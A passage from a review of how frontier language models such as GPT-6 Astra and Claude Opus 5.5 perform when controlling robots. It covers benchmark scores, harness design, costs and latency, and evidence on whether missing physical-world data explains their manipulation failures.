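Direct control can also hide abilities. In the memory tests by Jedlicki and colleagues, where the simulator carried out each chosen skill, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.3% of attempts after the corrections. On RoboDojo's Memory tasks, it succeeded in 38.7%. The tasks differ, but under direct control a model that remembers which object to pick up still fails if it drops the object. A fixed list of skills is therefore a fair test of planning, but not of everything GPT-6 Astra can do with a robot.

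### Failures, pauses and scores that don't line up

The first-place system on RoboDojo failed more than three in four attempts. JustRUA's best system completed 43.3% of its attempts, in a simulator that paused while the model ran.

Real scenes keep changing while the model plans. Williams describes pauses lasting seconds before each movement. In Galbot's walking test, the model took almost 40 seconds on average to plan about an eighth of a second of motion, and the simulated robot stood frozen in the meantime. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that the model is too slow to react to sudden changes.

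Later scores are hard to compare with the original 22.48%. Galbot's 26% for GPT-6 Astra alone comes from ten selected tasks. JustRUA's 50.3 is a progress score on 111 attempts, so the comparable figure is the official harness's 29.7 on the same attempts. A single system's score also varies with the test set. JustRUA's basic version, with full history and short motions, scored 42.4 on the first layout of every task, 35.9 on average over eight layouts, and 38.0 on the 111 attempts.

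*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that a strong harness, examples in the prompt and a large budget can bring GPT-6 Astra close to the maximum score on many separate benchmarks. On RoboDojo, however, demonstrations lowered its success. The difference may come from how each team chose and presented its examples. The same paper identifies the remaining difficulties as transfer between tasks, long jobs, recovery from failure, and limits on time, cost and safety.

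## Frontier models compared with one another

Most of the 2026 results so far come from one model, GPT-6 Astra, in many different harnesses, but comparing models requires testing several in the same harness. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) does this with four models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark that also ranks dedicated robot policies. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

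### RoboColiseum's tracks and harness

RoboColiseum has four tracks. In Instruction Following, the robot mostly has to pick up the object that fits a description, such as a colour, a number or an either-or condition. Spatial Reasoning covers positions, ordering and stacking. General Manipulation covers harder movements, such as pouring, scooping and two-armed tasks. Robustness repeats the instruction tasks with one thing changed: the lighting, the camera position, the image quality, the wording or the robot's starting pose.

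At each turn, the Agent2Act harness gives the model pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the robot's measured position, and a short record of earlier decisions and their effects. The model can also request depth readings, to which the simulator adds noise. It then outputs its goal, one or more target positions for the gripper, and a prediction of what it will see afterwards. Agent2Act discards targets that the arm can't reach, sends the arm to the best remaining one, and reports how far the arm ended up from that target. If every target is out of reach, Agent2Act returns the reasons and the model tries again.

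The prompt included the gripper's dimensions and some general advice about contact, but no tips for particular tasks.

Each task score is the average credit for the task's steps, so a score of 97 does not mean that the robot finished 97% of its attempts. Each track score is the average of its task scores, and the overall score is the average of the four track scores. Every model attempted each case once, in identical scenes. Three models used high reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Argon used medium effort because it responded too slowly at high effort, and the lower setting may account for some of its lower scores.

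| System | Overall | Instructions | Spatial | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (robot policy) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot policy) | 76.9 | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| DM0.5 (robot policy) | 70.8 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 |
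| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 (robot policy) | 65.0 | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 |

Three of the four general models beat every listed policy at following instructions and at spatial reasoning, but all four scored at least 16 points below every listed policy on manipulation. Without the manipulation track, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would each average about 86, roughly 5 points more than Paimon. The overall gap of 0.3 points between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to be meaningful with one run per case.

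### What went wrong in manipulation

The general models' weakness at handling objects also lowered their spatial scores. All four scored zero on stacking bowls, a spatial task, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the bowl's rim until they ran out of steps. On the other seven spatial tasks, Opus 5.5 averaged 94 and GPT-6 Astra 90.

Within the manipulation track, the scores varied much more between tasks than between models. These are seven of its ten tasks:

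| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 86 | 81 | 68 | 81 |
| Put a block in a box | 83 | 80 | 81 | 75 |
| Hold a pot | 41 | 23 | 60 | 0 |
| Sort packages | 39 | 41 | 54 | 56 |
| Pour out a workpiece | 11 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Clean a desktop | 7 | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Sort items continuously | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the failures in this track to a limited understanding of affordances. In their clearest example, GPT-6 Astra brought the grippers toward a pot at a bad angle when given the benchmark's own instruction. When the team added explicit guidance on how to grasp it, the model took the pot by the handles with both hands and held it more steadily.

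This is an illustration from recorded runs, and the team did not report a success rate with the hint. It suggests that the arms and control software were good enough, and that the model failed because it did not plan to use the handles that way. That is a planning error, but at a lower level than choosing a subtask, since "pick up the pot" would have been an adequate command for a trained low-level policy. Older Gemini models had already matched people on RoboBench's multiple-choice questions about where to grip and how to move, yet Gemini 4 Argon scored zero on the pot, so choosing the right grip from a list is evidently easier than coming up with it during a task.

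Hints would not have fixed every failure. In separate trials, GPT-6 Astra fitted a round block into its hole but did not align an Ethernet plug or a phone charger accurately enough. It also failed to stack bowls with multi-fingered hands, even after the team gave it the positions of the palm and each finger.

### Degraded images

In the Robustness track, the team degraded the images by dropping frames, covering part of a lens or adding noise. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by far the most, from 96 to 18. GPT-6 Astra went from 99 to 68, Gemini 4 Argon from 86 to 60, and Opus 5.5 from 97 to 76. Models that score almost the same on clean images can therefore score very differently on poor ones, which matters for a robot whose camera gets dirty.

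The other changes each lowered scores by 6 to 20 points. Even rewording the instruction lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 13 points, which is odd for a language model that otherwise followed almost every instruction. Part of each drop may come from something other than the change itself, and it's hard to tell how much without repeated runs. Bad images still clearly had a larger effect than the other changes on Sol, and probably on GPT-6 Astra.

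### Taking the harness apart

Huang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of Agent2Act one at a time, using GPT-6 Astra as the model. They ran each version once on each of ten instruction-following tasks.

| Version of the harness | Tasks completed | Decisions per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 32.5 |
| No report of how far each motion missed | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 58.3 |
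| No depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | – |
| No gripper dimensions or advice on contact | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| No check of the planned position against the image | 8 of 10 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| Approximate motions allowed | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Commands for joint angles | 8 of 10 | about the same | 19.6 |

The differences in completed tasks are one or two out of ten, so they could all be chance. The number of decisions changed more. Without the report on missed motions, the model needed twice as many decisions, because it could not easily tell whether an action had worked and often repeated it. Without the gripper's dimensions, it tended to keep its first gripper angle and needed three times as many decisions. Failures can raise these averages, though, because a failing attempt can run for a long time.

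That effect is clearest in the test of history. On four layouts of the task of putting a block in a box, the model succeeded on all four with a record of its earlier decisions and on two without it. Without the record, average time doubled from 65 to 132 minutes, almost entirely because of the two failures, which took more than three hours each. In both, the model picked up the block, then repeatedly tried the same placement. On the two layouts where both versions succeeded, average runtimes were similar.

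Most models in Anthropic's arm tests did only slightly worse with a shortened history, but that history always included the last few turns. This test removed the record of past actions entirely. The last few steps probably matter most, since they include the placement that has just failed.

### The same models in other harnesses

All four models used the same harness, Agent2Act, but it may suit some of them better than others. The component tests used only GPT-6 Astra, which needed three times as many decisions without the gripper's dimensions. It is unknown whether the same is true of Opus 5.5.

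Results on RoboLab-120, the full set of 120 simulated tasks in the RoboLab benchmark, show that the harness can reverse the models' ranking. Gemini 4 Argon came last of the general models on RoboColiseum. In the AMP1 harness, it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on RoboLab-120, according to *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra reached 74.8% in Nvidia's Astranomy harness. AMP1 lets the model write code and commands a whole trajectory at once, whereas Astranomy does not allow code and requests one small movement at a time.

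GPT-6 Astra's score on these tasks also varies a lot with its budget and harness. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that it succeeded in 57.1% of attempts with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. On RoboDojo, the model had led the public policies in simulation with the official harness. The leaner harness in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* raised its success rate from 40% to 100% at stacking blocks by verbal instruction, and from 36% to 98% at imitating a sorting sequence. These gains are larger than most of the gaps between models on RoboColiseum.

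*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* reports that ready-made routines for grasping and placing lowered the success rate of stronger models. Earlier, JustRUA similarly found that named skills did not raise GPT-6 Astra's score.

### A humanoid with time to practise

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has built two robot tests of its own. In October 2026 it previewed AA-Robotics, in which models control physical robot arms in its lab. A month later it added AA-Robotics-Sim, in which they control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks in four groups:

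- reasoning tasks, in which the robot plays a given melody on a toy piano, makes a checkmating move on a chessboard, or adds a number on an abacus;
- pick-and-place tasks, in which it carries a box to a shelf, puts a dish in a dishwasher rack, or moves all the laundry from a chair into a washing machine;
- assembly and tool tasks, in which it fits a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, pours water through a coffee dripper, or waters every potted plant;
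- a walking task, in which it reaches a goal without moving a package.

Each model worked inside a coding agent. For every task, it first had five consecutive practice episodes, each in a new scene, during which it could write notes, code and reusable skills. The company then kept only those files. Each of the ten scored episodes used another new scene, with a different room, lighting, layout and details, and started with a fresh copy of the files. Because of this practice, the models were not working zero-shot.

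An episode scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41.

Fable 5.2 and Sol differ by only two successes, which could easily be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 18 successes is more convincing, but less so than it would be with 100 independent attempts. All ten scored episodes of a task start from the same notes, so one lucky or unlucky practice session affects all ten. Several separate practice sessions per task would have better shown how reliable the lead is.

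### Perfect piano, no laundry

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor. Every model tested completed the walking task every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had 40 successes on these four tasks and 21 on the other six.

None of those 21 came from the laundry task. Across all the models, none of the 90 episodes ended with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five ended with the dish in the rack.

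The models could probably plan these chores in the ordinary sense, since any language model in this report could write "Pick up the dish, walk to the dishwasher, put the dish in the rack." Poor vision doesn't fully explain the failures either. The abacus task requires GPT-6.2 Astra to read the beads and then move the right ones, and it did this in ten different scenes. A model that can do that should usually be able to find a dish on a table, although a rumpled shirt on a chair is harder to make out.

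The most likely cause is how each object has to be handled. Piano keys and abacus beads stay attached to the instrument, so the robot can press or push them without holding them. The conveyor part has to be held and fitted precisely, but it is presumably rigid, so its position in the hand is predictable. A dish has a thin edge and can slip, and laundry changes shape when gripped. All four models failed on the RoboColiseum bowls in the same way, at the rim.

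The pot suggests a second possibility, that the models could carry out a good grip but did not think of one. Two extra conditions would help separate the causes. If a hint about how to hold the dish raised success, the models were choosing poor grips. If giving them the dish's exact position raised it, they were misjudging where it was. If neither helped, the remaining cause would be the handling itself.

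Practice may also have widened the difference between the tasks. Once a model has played the melody in practice, it can save the program that worked and adapt it to the next piano. Five episodes may be too few for a model to get a dish into the rack even once, and without a success it has only failures to record.

### On real arms

A second comparison of model versions used physical robots. The robot infrastructure company XDOF runs Ember-0, a test of 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, that difference is too large to be chance. XDOF used six identical workstations, and people labelled the missed grasps and collisions.

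GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model in this test to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Since the model can handle some cloth, its zero on the simulated laundry looks more like a limit of that robot and its three-fingered hands, or of the simulated cloth, than a fixed limit of the model.

In smaller trials by Huang and colleagues on a physical two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra could pick up and stack blocks from ordinary pictures alone, though slowly. It repeatedly failed to fold a towel or to fold a garment in half until it also received depth readings from the robot's own cameras, and then it succeeded at both. It failed at a longer folding sequence even with depth readings. The team judged these trials by eye and did not report the number of attempts.

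Scores on real robots also depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. Robots' Last Exam, a set of real workplace jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, opened to the public in late November 2026 with ten scenes. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation in this test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on Ember-0 within days of that result. Because both leading models scored zero, Robots' Last Exam also can't show which of them is better.

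### Time and money per task

Two sources give prices that include the cost of failure. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reports costs from Nvidia's Astranomy study on RoboLab-120. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) gives prices for the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, the real-robot version of RoboDojo. The table also includes figures from RoboColiseum and from the memory tests by Jedlicki and colleagues.

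| Test | Success rate | Time | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra (Jedlicki and colleagues) | 92.1% | about 3 minutes per attempt | $0.39 per attempt |
| RoboLab-120, GPT-6 Astra, separate calls with no memory | 66.3% | – | $1.96 per task |
| RoboLab-120, GPT-6 Astra as an agent | 74.8% | – | $36.40 per success |
| RoboColiseum, ten instruction tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 32.5 minutes per task | – |
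| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks, best general model | about 1 in 10 | about 30 minutes per completed task | $115 per completed task |

Each attempt at a memory task took only 9.5 model calls on average, and each call could order a complete movement to a new position. At 18 seconds per call, an attempt took an estimated three minutes.

The two RoboLab prices are for the same model. For each success, the agent used about 30.9 million tokens (the units of text and image data that a provider bills for), some 190 times as many as the separate calls, but it cost only about 19 times as much. Most of the agent's tokens were probably its own history, which it re-reads at every step. Jedlicki and colleagues paid $10 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6 Astra and $1 for input the provider had already stored, and the agent's tokens cost about $1.18 per million on average.

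That extra money raised the agent's success rate by 8.5 points, but spending it on retries may be better. If failures were independent, at least one of two cheap attempts would succeed 89% of the time, for less than $4 in total. But failures probably cluster on the same hard tasks, and a retry is possible only if the robot notices that it failed and the scene is still workable. A reliable check of success would therefore be valuable.

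A leaner harness can also reduce costs without lowering the success rate. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* reports that GPT-6 Astra used 65% fewer tokens with such a harness and had a 14% higher success rate.

Playground's figures of thirty minutes and $115 per completed task include failed attempts, which account for most of the time and money because the best model completes only one hard task in ten. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground projects that if progress since September continued for another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, at roughly three minutes and $12 each. The projection assumes no improvement in speed or price, so the whole saving comes from fewer failures. If progress returned to its slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks, and each completed task would cost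 about $46.

The fast projection is based on about three months of results, and two models released eight days apart account for much of the rise. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, the early gains may be easier to get than later ones. The slower projection is based on a longer record, but that record mostly predates general-purpose models taking the lead.

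Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that a BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, and that a single response from GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds. Two responses would use up the whole 37 seconds, leaving the robot no time to move. In one test that Huxiu describes, GPT-6 Astra took four hours to put a pen in a pen holder, at a cost of $55.

Time matters less for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as tidying a room overnight. The limits there are the model's price and the damage a failed attempt can do. Paying $12 for a single attempt at a chore would look reasonable only if the chore took a person well over half an hour, and nobody would pay that if only one attempt in ten succeeded.

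## Whether missing physical-world data explains the failures

By late 2026, the strongest general models usually picked out the right object in a robot test but often failed to handle it. On RoboColiseum, most of the general models that Huang and colleagues tested followed instructions better than the robot policies did, but all of them were worse at manipulation. The usual explanation is that the models learned mostly from the web, which contains very little about physical action.

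A model trained on a web photograph of a mug captioned "my new favourite mug" can learn what mugs look like and what people call them. The photograph doesn't record the mug's distance or weight, how hard a gripper would have to squeeze the handle, what the mug looks like from a robot's wrist, or what would happen if the gripper closed two centimetres too high. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes web data as a source of visual and linguistic structure with few labels for robot actions.

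The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the models fail mainly because their weights lack the knowledge needed to judge actions, not because the set-up stops them from using what they know. The second is that they would gain this knowledge from data that records depth, contact, force, a robot's viewpoint and the results of actions, but not from more ordinary training. Both claims have to hold because a model that lacks the knowledge today could still learn it from ordinary data as it is scaled up.

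### What each explanation predicts

If missing physical-world data explains the failures, models should mostly misjudge distances, grips and outcomes, and rarely misname things. Training a model on physical data, with everything else held the same, should raise its success on robot tasks more than an equal amount of other training. Models that improve at coding or mathematics without new physical data should improve little at controlling robots.

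Other explanations predict that success will rise without any physical data:

| Rival explanation | Change that should raise success |
|---|---|
| Poor interface | Commands the model can express easily, and room to correct mistakes |
| Mismatch of vocabulary | Commands reworded to fit the low-level policy's training labels |
| Weak memory | A better record of earlier images and steps |
| Low image resolution | Sharper pictures or more camera views |
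| Too little general capability | A stronger general model in the same harness |

These explanations could all be partly true, but two apply only to certain failures. Vocabulary matters only when the model sends words to a trained policy, so it may have hurt GPT-4o in Hi Robot but can't explain a missed grasp when the model controls the robot directly. Weak memory explains failures on tasks with hidden or moved objects, but not a gripper closing above a box in plain view.

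### Changing the set-up and keeping the weights

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, tested the interface and the images using GPT-6 Astra. They started from a set-up modelled on π0.5's, with small pictures and commands for joint angles. They then changed one part at a time and carried the best setting forward. Each version made 60 attempts, three at each of 20 tasks from the RoboLab benchmark. These are some of the success rates:

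| Part changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each movement | 30 steps: 21.7% | 8 steps: 58.3% |
| Camera views | Outside view only: 30.0% | Outside and wrist views: 65.0% |
| Picture size in pixels | 224 × 126: 65.0% | 640 × 360: 83.3% |
| Separate written plan | With a plan: 61.7% | Without: 65.0% |
| Moves per decision | One: 83.3% | Short sequences allowed: 90.0% |

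Overall, success rose from 43.3% to 90.0% with the same weights, so more than half of the original failures evidently came from the set-up. With 60 attempts per version, gaps of less than about 17 points could be chance. The overall gain is far larger than that, but the last two rows mean little by themselves. Removing old pictures from the model's history made little difference, so memory was not the limit on these tasks.

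To find the ability behind the successes, Wu and colleagues also made GPT-6 Astra work out joint angles without the help of software, and its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. The data hypothesis predicts this weakness because joint angles are common in robot data and rare elsewhere. But a short program can convert gripper positions into joint angles, so the model doesn't need to do this itself.

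They then had the model estimate where objects were. Sharper pictures and more reasoning each cut its average error by about a third, to 9 cm. Moving closer before estimating cut it to 7 cm. In failed grasps, the gripper was 11 cm from the target on average. They conclude that the model's success depends mainly on spatial perception.

That conclusion fits most of the numbers. The exception is that high reasoning effort gave better position estimates than medium effort but a lower success rate (51.7% against 58.3%), though that gap is small enough to be chance. An average error of 9 cm is wider than the gripper's opening of about 8.5 cm, so a model that succeeds nine times in ten must be correcting its aim as it approaches. On a real arm, the failures came on tasks that left little room for correction, such as turning a small tap switch or fitting flowers into a vase whose opening was barely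 visible from the tilted wrist camera. Resolution alone accounted for a good part of the errors. The rest are consistent with missing data, since web photographs don't record distance.

Extra steps can also make up for missing knowledge. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success on RoboDojo, to 81.9%, with the precision tasks gaining most. The model had studied demonstrations beforehand in both cases, and its weights did not change. It seems to work by trial and error, much as a person can usually open an unfamiliar latch by fiddling with it. The paper also reports that safety rules and mechanical limits prevented many retries on real robots, and that without demonstrations the model had trouble working out how unfamiliar mechanisms operate.

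*VIA* (2026) provides the most direct support for the general-capability explanation. It tested three unmodified OpenAI models in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 38% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 73% and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. Claude models showed a similar trend. But a newer model usually has more of everything that goes into training, possibly including physical-world data, so an outsider can't tell from such a ranking which factor mattered.

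*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) argues that better interfaces can let VLMs use abilities they already have. Its system, RoboDawn, gives a VLM a way of commanding the robot that people find intuitive, along with a single demonstration in the prompt, and it gained a lot from that demonstration. However, the demonstration is itself robot data, so this result does not fully separate a poor interface from missing data as explanations for the failures.

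### Teaching a model about materials and weight

A stronger test changes only what the model has learned. Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* with InstructBLIP, a leading open VLM at the time. They argued that internet data contains few examples of physical reasoning about individual objects, and built the PhysObjects dataset to supply some.

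The pictures came from videos people had filmed in homes. Crowd workers labelled eight properties: mass, fragility, deformability, material, transparency, contents, whether a container can carry liquid, and whether it is sealed. They provided 39,600 labels, three for each of 13,200 examples, and software labelled another 417,000 examples based on the objects' categories.

Few people can give a sponge a deformability score out of ten, so for mass, fragility and deformability the workers compared two objects. The model had to turn these comparisons into something it could learn. For an object *o* and a property *c*, the team asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object is fragile, and took the ratio

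s(*o*, *c*) = p(*yes* | *o*, *c*) / p(*no* | *o*, *c*)

They then estimated the chance that a person would rank object 1 above object 2 as

s(*o*₁, *c*) / (s(*o*₁, *c*) + s(*o*₂, *c*))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for a water glass and 0.2 for a key. The ratios are 4 and 0.25, so the formula gives a 94% chance that a person would call the glass more fragile. Training adjusts the model until these chances match the workers' choices.

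The training raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on objects it had not trained on from 66.2% to 87.5%. Before the training, it did worse than a language model that scored 72.6% with only the name of each object's category and some examples, so the image was adding nothing useful. The largest gain was in identifying what a container held, from 35.1% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on density and liquid capacity, which the team had kept out of the training, also rose from 59.8% to 71.7%. Training on a tenth of the dataset produced much of the improvement.

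The planning test kept the planner fixed. GPT-4 received a list of the objects in a photographed scene and a list of robot skills, asked the VLM whatever questions it needed, and wrote a plan. A person who was not on the team judged 51 plans:

| VLM answering GPT-4's questions | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 56.9% |
| InstructBLIP after training on PhysObjects | 88.2% |

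Most of the gain came from requests that combined several properties, such as finding a metal container that can hold water. On these, the robot scored 27.8% both with the original VLM and with no VLM, and 94.4% with the trained one. On a real arm, using skills that the team made sure would work, the robot completed 9 of 10 tasks with the trained VLM and 4 of 10 with the original. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result on the 51 plans is very unlikely to be due to chance.

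This is good evidence that missing knowledge about objects can cause bad plans, because only the VLM's training changed. But it covers a narrow part of the hypothesis. The team chose tasks that depended on the properties they had taught. The labels are human judgements about still pictures, so they contain no information about contact or force. Gao and colleagues left out friction because it is hard to judge without touching an object. Identifying the heavier of two boxes also doesn't establish whether the arm can lift either one. InstructBLIP is several generations old, and GPT-4.1 did well on PAC Bench's question about sealed objects without any such training, so ordinary model improvements have supplied at least some of the knowledge in PhysObjects.

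### Google's robot-tuned models

Google has tested broader training on its own models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training in embodied reasoning. This improved its ability to point to things in a picture, locate objects in three dimensions and choose grasps. Its accuracy at pointing to parts of objects rose from 46.1% to 71.3%.

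Google then had both models control a simulated robot with two arms by writing code. The software could move the grippers, but it did not use any other model for vision, so each model had to find the objects and choose the grasps itself. Neither had trained on robot movements. Each made 50 attempts at each of seven tasks:

| Model | Average | Lift a banana | Put a bowl on a rack | Pack a toy in a box |
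|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 34% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | 53% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten demonstrations in the prompt | 51% | 94% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER, ten demonstrations in the prompt | 65% | 96% | 36% | 54% |

Success nearly doubled after the training, with the same starting model and harness. The robot-tuned model's low score on Butter-Bench is harder to interpret, because the general model it trailed may have been larger. But the last two rows show that ten demonstrations raised the untuned model's average by almost as much as the training did, although they also changed the interface, since the models then wrote out gripper positions instead of code. The tuned model still led by 14 points when both had the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not fully replace the training.

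The experiment supports the claim that physical-world training helps, but it can't show that other training wouldn't, because it didn't include a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with an equal amount of extra training in something else. Without demonstrations, Gemini Robotics-ER succeeded in 25% of attempts on a real two-armed robot. It never folded a dress, mostly because its grasps weren't precise enough.

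Google has since released three more versions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that version 1.5 did better on embodied reasoning when it had more time to think, a gain that needed no new data. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented version 1.6 as better at spatial reasoning, combining several camera views and detecting success.

The latest version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out on July 30, 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it takes in continuous video and directs any VLA that a developer connects to it. In one test, it sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It also found the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Its lead over other frontier models in judging progress supports the case for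 training models specifically in this skill, but a planner that misjudges progress in about four frames out of ten will still often move on at the wrong time.

Google also tested version 2 as a planner in three modes, with its commands carried out by a real VLA, a simulated VLA, or a person operating the robot remotely. The human operator removes most movement failures, so that mode comes close to testing the planner alone. Version 2 beat version 1.6 in all three modes, but it was built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the comparison mixes the effect of robot training with that of a newer general model. It lacks results for Gemini 3.5 Flash itself in the same modes, which would help separate the two effects.

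### When better answers don't become better movements

Several studies have tested whether physical training of a VLM carries over when the VLM is turned into a low-level policy. *VLM4VLA* (2026), from Tsinghua University, fine-tuned VLMs on seven embodied skills, including pointing, estimating depth and answering questions about robot scenes. Improving a VLM on a skill did not reliably produce a better policy. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise notes that such training can raise benchmark scores without improving action prediction.

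But the Tsinghua study also found that training the VLM's vision encoder on signals relevant to control improved the resulting policies every time, even when the team froze the encoder during later training. The content of the data therefore seems to matter more than whether it is labeled physical. A model can learn to answer "which object is closer?" from patterns in the answers without learning to judge distance well enough to grasp an object.

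*Embodied-R1.5* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A policy built on a VLM with embodied training scored 92.4% on a simulated benchmark, and π0.5 came second with 72.7%. The two policies differ in their base models and in much of their training, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence of how much the embodied training alone helped.

All of this concerns policies that output movements. A planner's job is closer to answering questions, so training that fails to improve a policy might still improve a planner, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

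### Knowing what to do and how to do it

In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues at Luma AI (2026) asked which part of the job a general model is missing. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open VLM with 27 billion parameters. In their harness, the model names objects, and separate software finds them and measures their positions with depth cameras. The model commands gripper positions without any ready-made grasps.

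On a two-armed version of the 120 RoboLab tasks, the untrained model succeeded in 8.3% of scenes. Its plans named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, and in 70% its request to the vision software also returned every object it needed. When both the plan and the request were right, it still succeeded only 9% of the time. Of its movement commands, 36% were correct, 32% specified positions the arm couldn't reach, 15% had the right aim but the wrong position, and 16% were pointless, such as carrying an empty gripper.

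The team then trained the model in simulation on 40 simple tasks, such as lifting, stacking and turning objects, none of which appear in the test. The model first learned from its own successful attempts. For tasks it never solved, the team replayed partial attempts up to a promising point and let the model try different continuations. A longer period of reinforcement learning followed, with small rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting an object and a much larger one for finishing the task. This training, which produced the model called ZAP, used no real robot data or examples from a stronger model.

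| Model | Success in the two-armed test |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B, untrained | 8.3% |
| After learning from 455 successful attempts | 17.2% |
| After learning from 3,900 successful attempts | 58.3% |
| ZAP, after reinforcement learning as well | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in the same harness | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the same harness | 61.2% |

After training, 85% of the movement commands were correct, and the trained and untrained models still agreed on objects, destination and order in more than 90% of scenes. On ten real tasks with three attempts each, ZAP and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, but ZAP averaged 146 seconds per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 397. With the same weights, ZAP scored 55.9% on a simulated one-armed robot that it had never trained on.

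This is the strongest evidence for a narrow form of the data hypothesis. Supplying the missing experience of movements and their results raised success about ninefold, and supplying more of it helped more. That experience doesn't have to come from real robots. MolmoAct2, a VLA that learned from robot demonstrations, showed the opposite pattern. It put a Rubik's cube into a bowl in all three attempts but failed all three times to put it *behind* the bowl.

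The division into "what" and "how" makes the untrained model look somewhat better than it is. The harness measured the objects' positions, so the model didn't have to do the hardest part of seeing. The study counts carrying an empty gripper as a failure of movement, but this failure also means the model didn't check whether the last step had worked, which is part of a planner's job. The 95% applies to tabletop tasks where a correct plan is usually short.

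Other work also finds that recent models rarely pick the wrong object. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that frontier models under direct control acted on the object, order and category they had stated, even with unfamiliar objects and distractions in view. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025), however, found that older VLMs' knowledge was poorly suited to recognising objects on a tabletop until they had trained on robot data.

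The interface also had a large effect in the Luma experiments. A good harness gave the large model, GPT-6 Astra, much of the benefit that training gave the small one. Astra succeeded in 29 of 30 real attempts with the ZAP harness, but in 11 of 30 with another company's.

### Coding skill and robot skill

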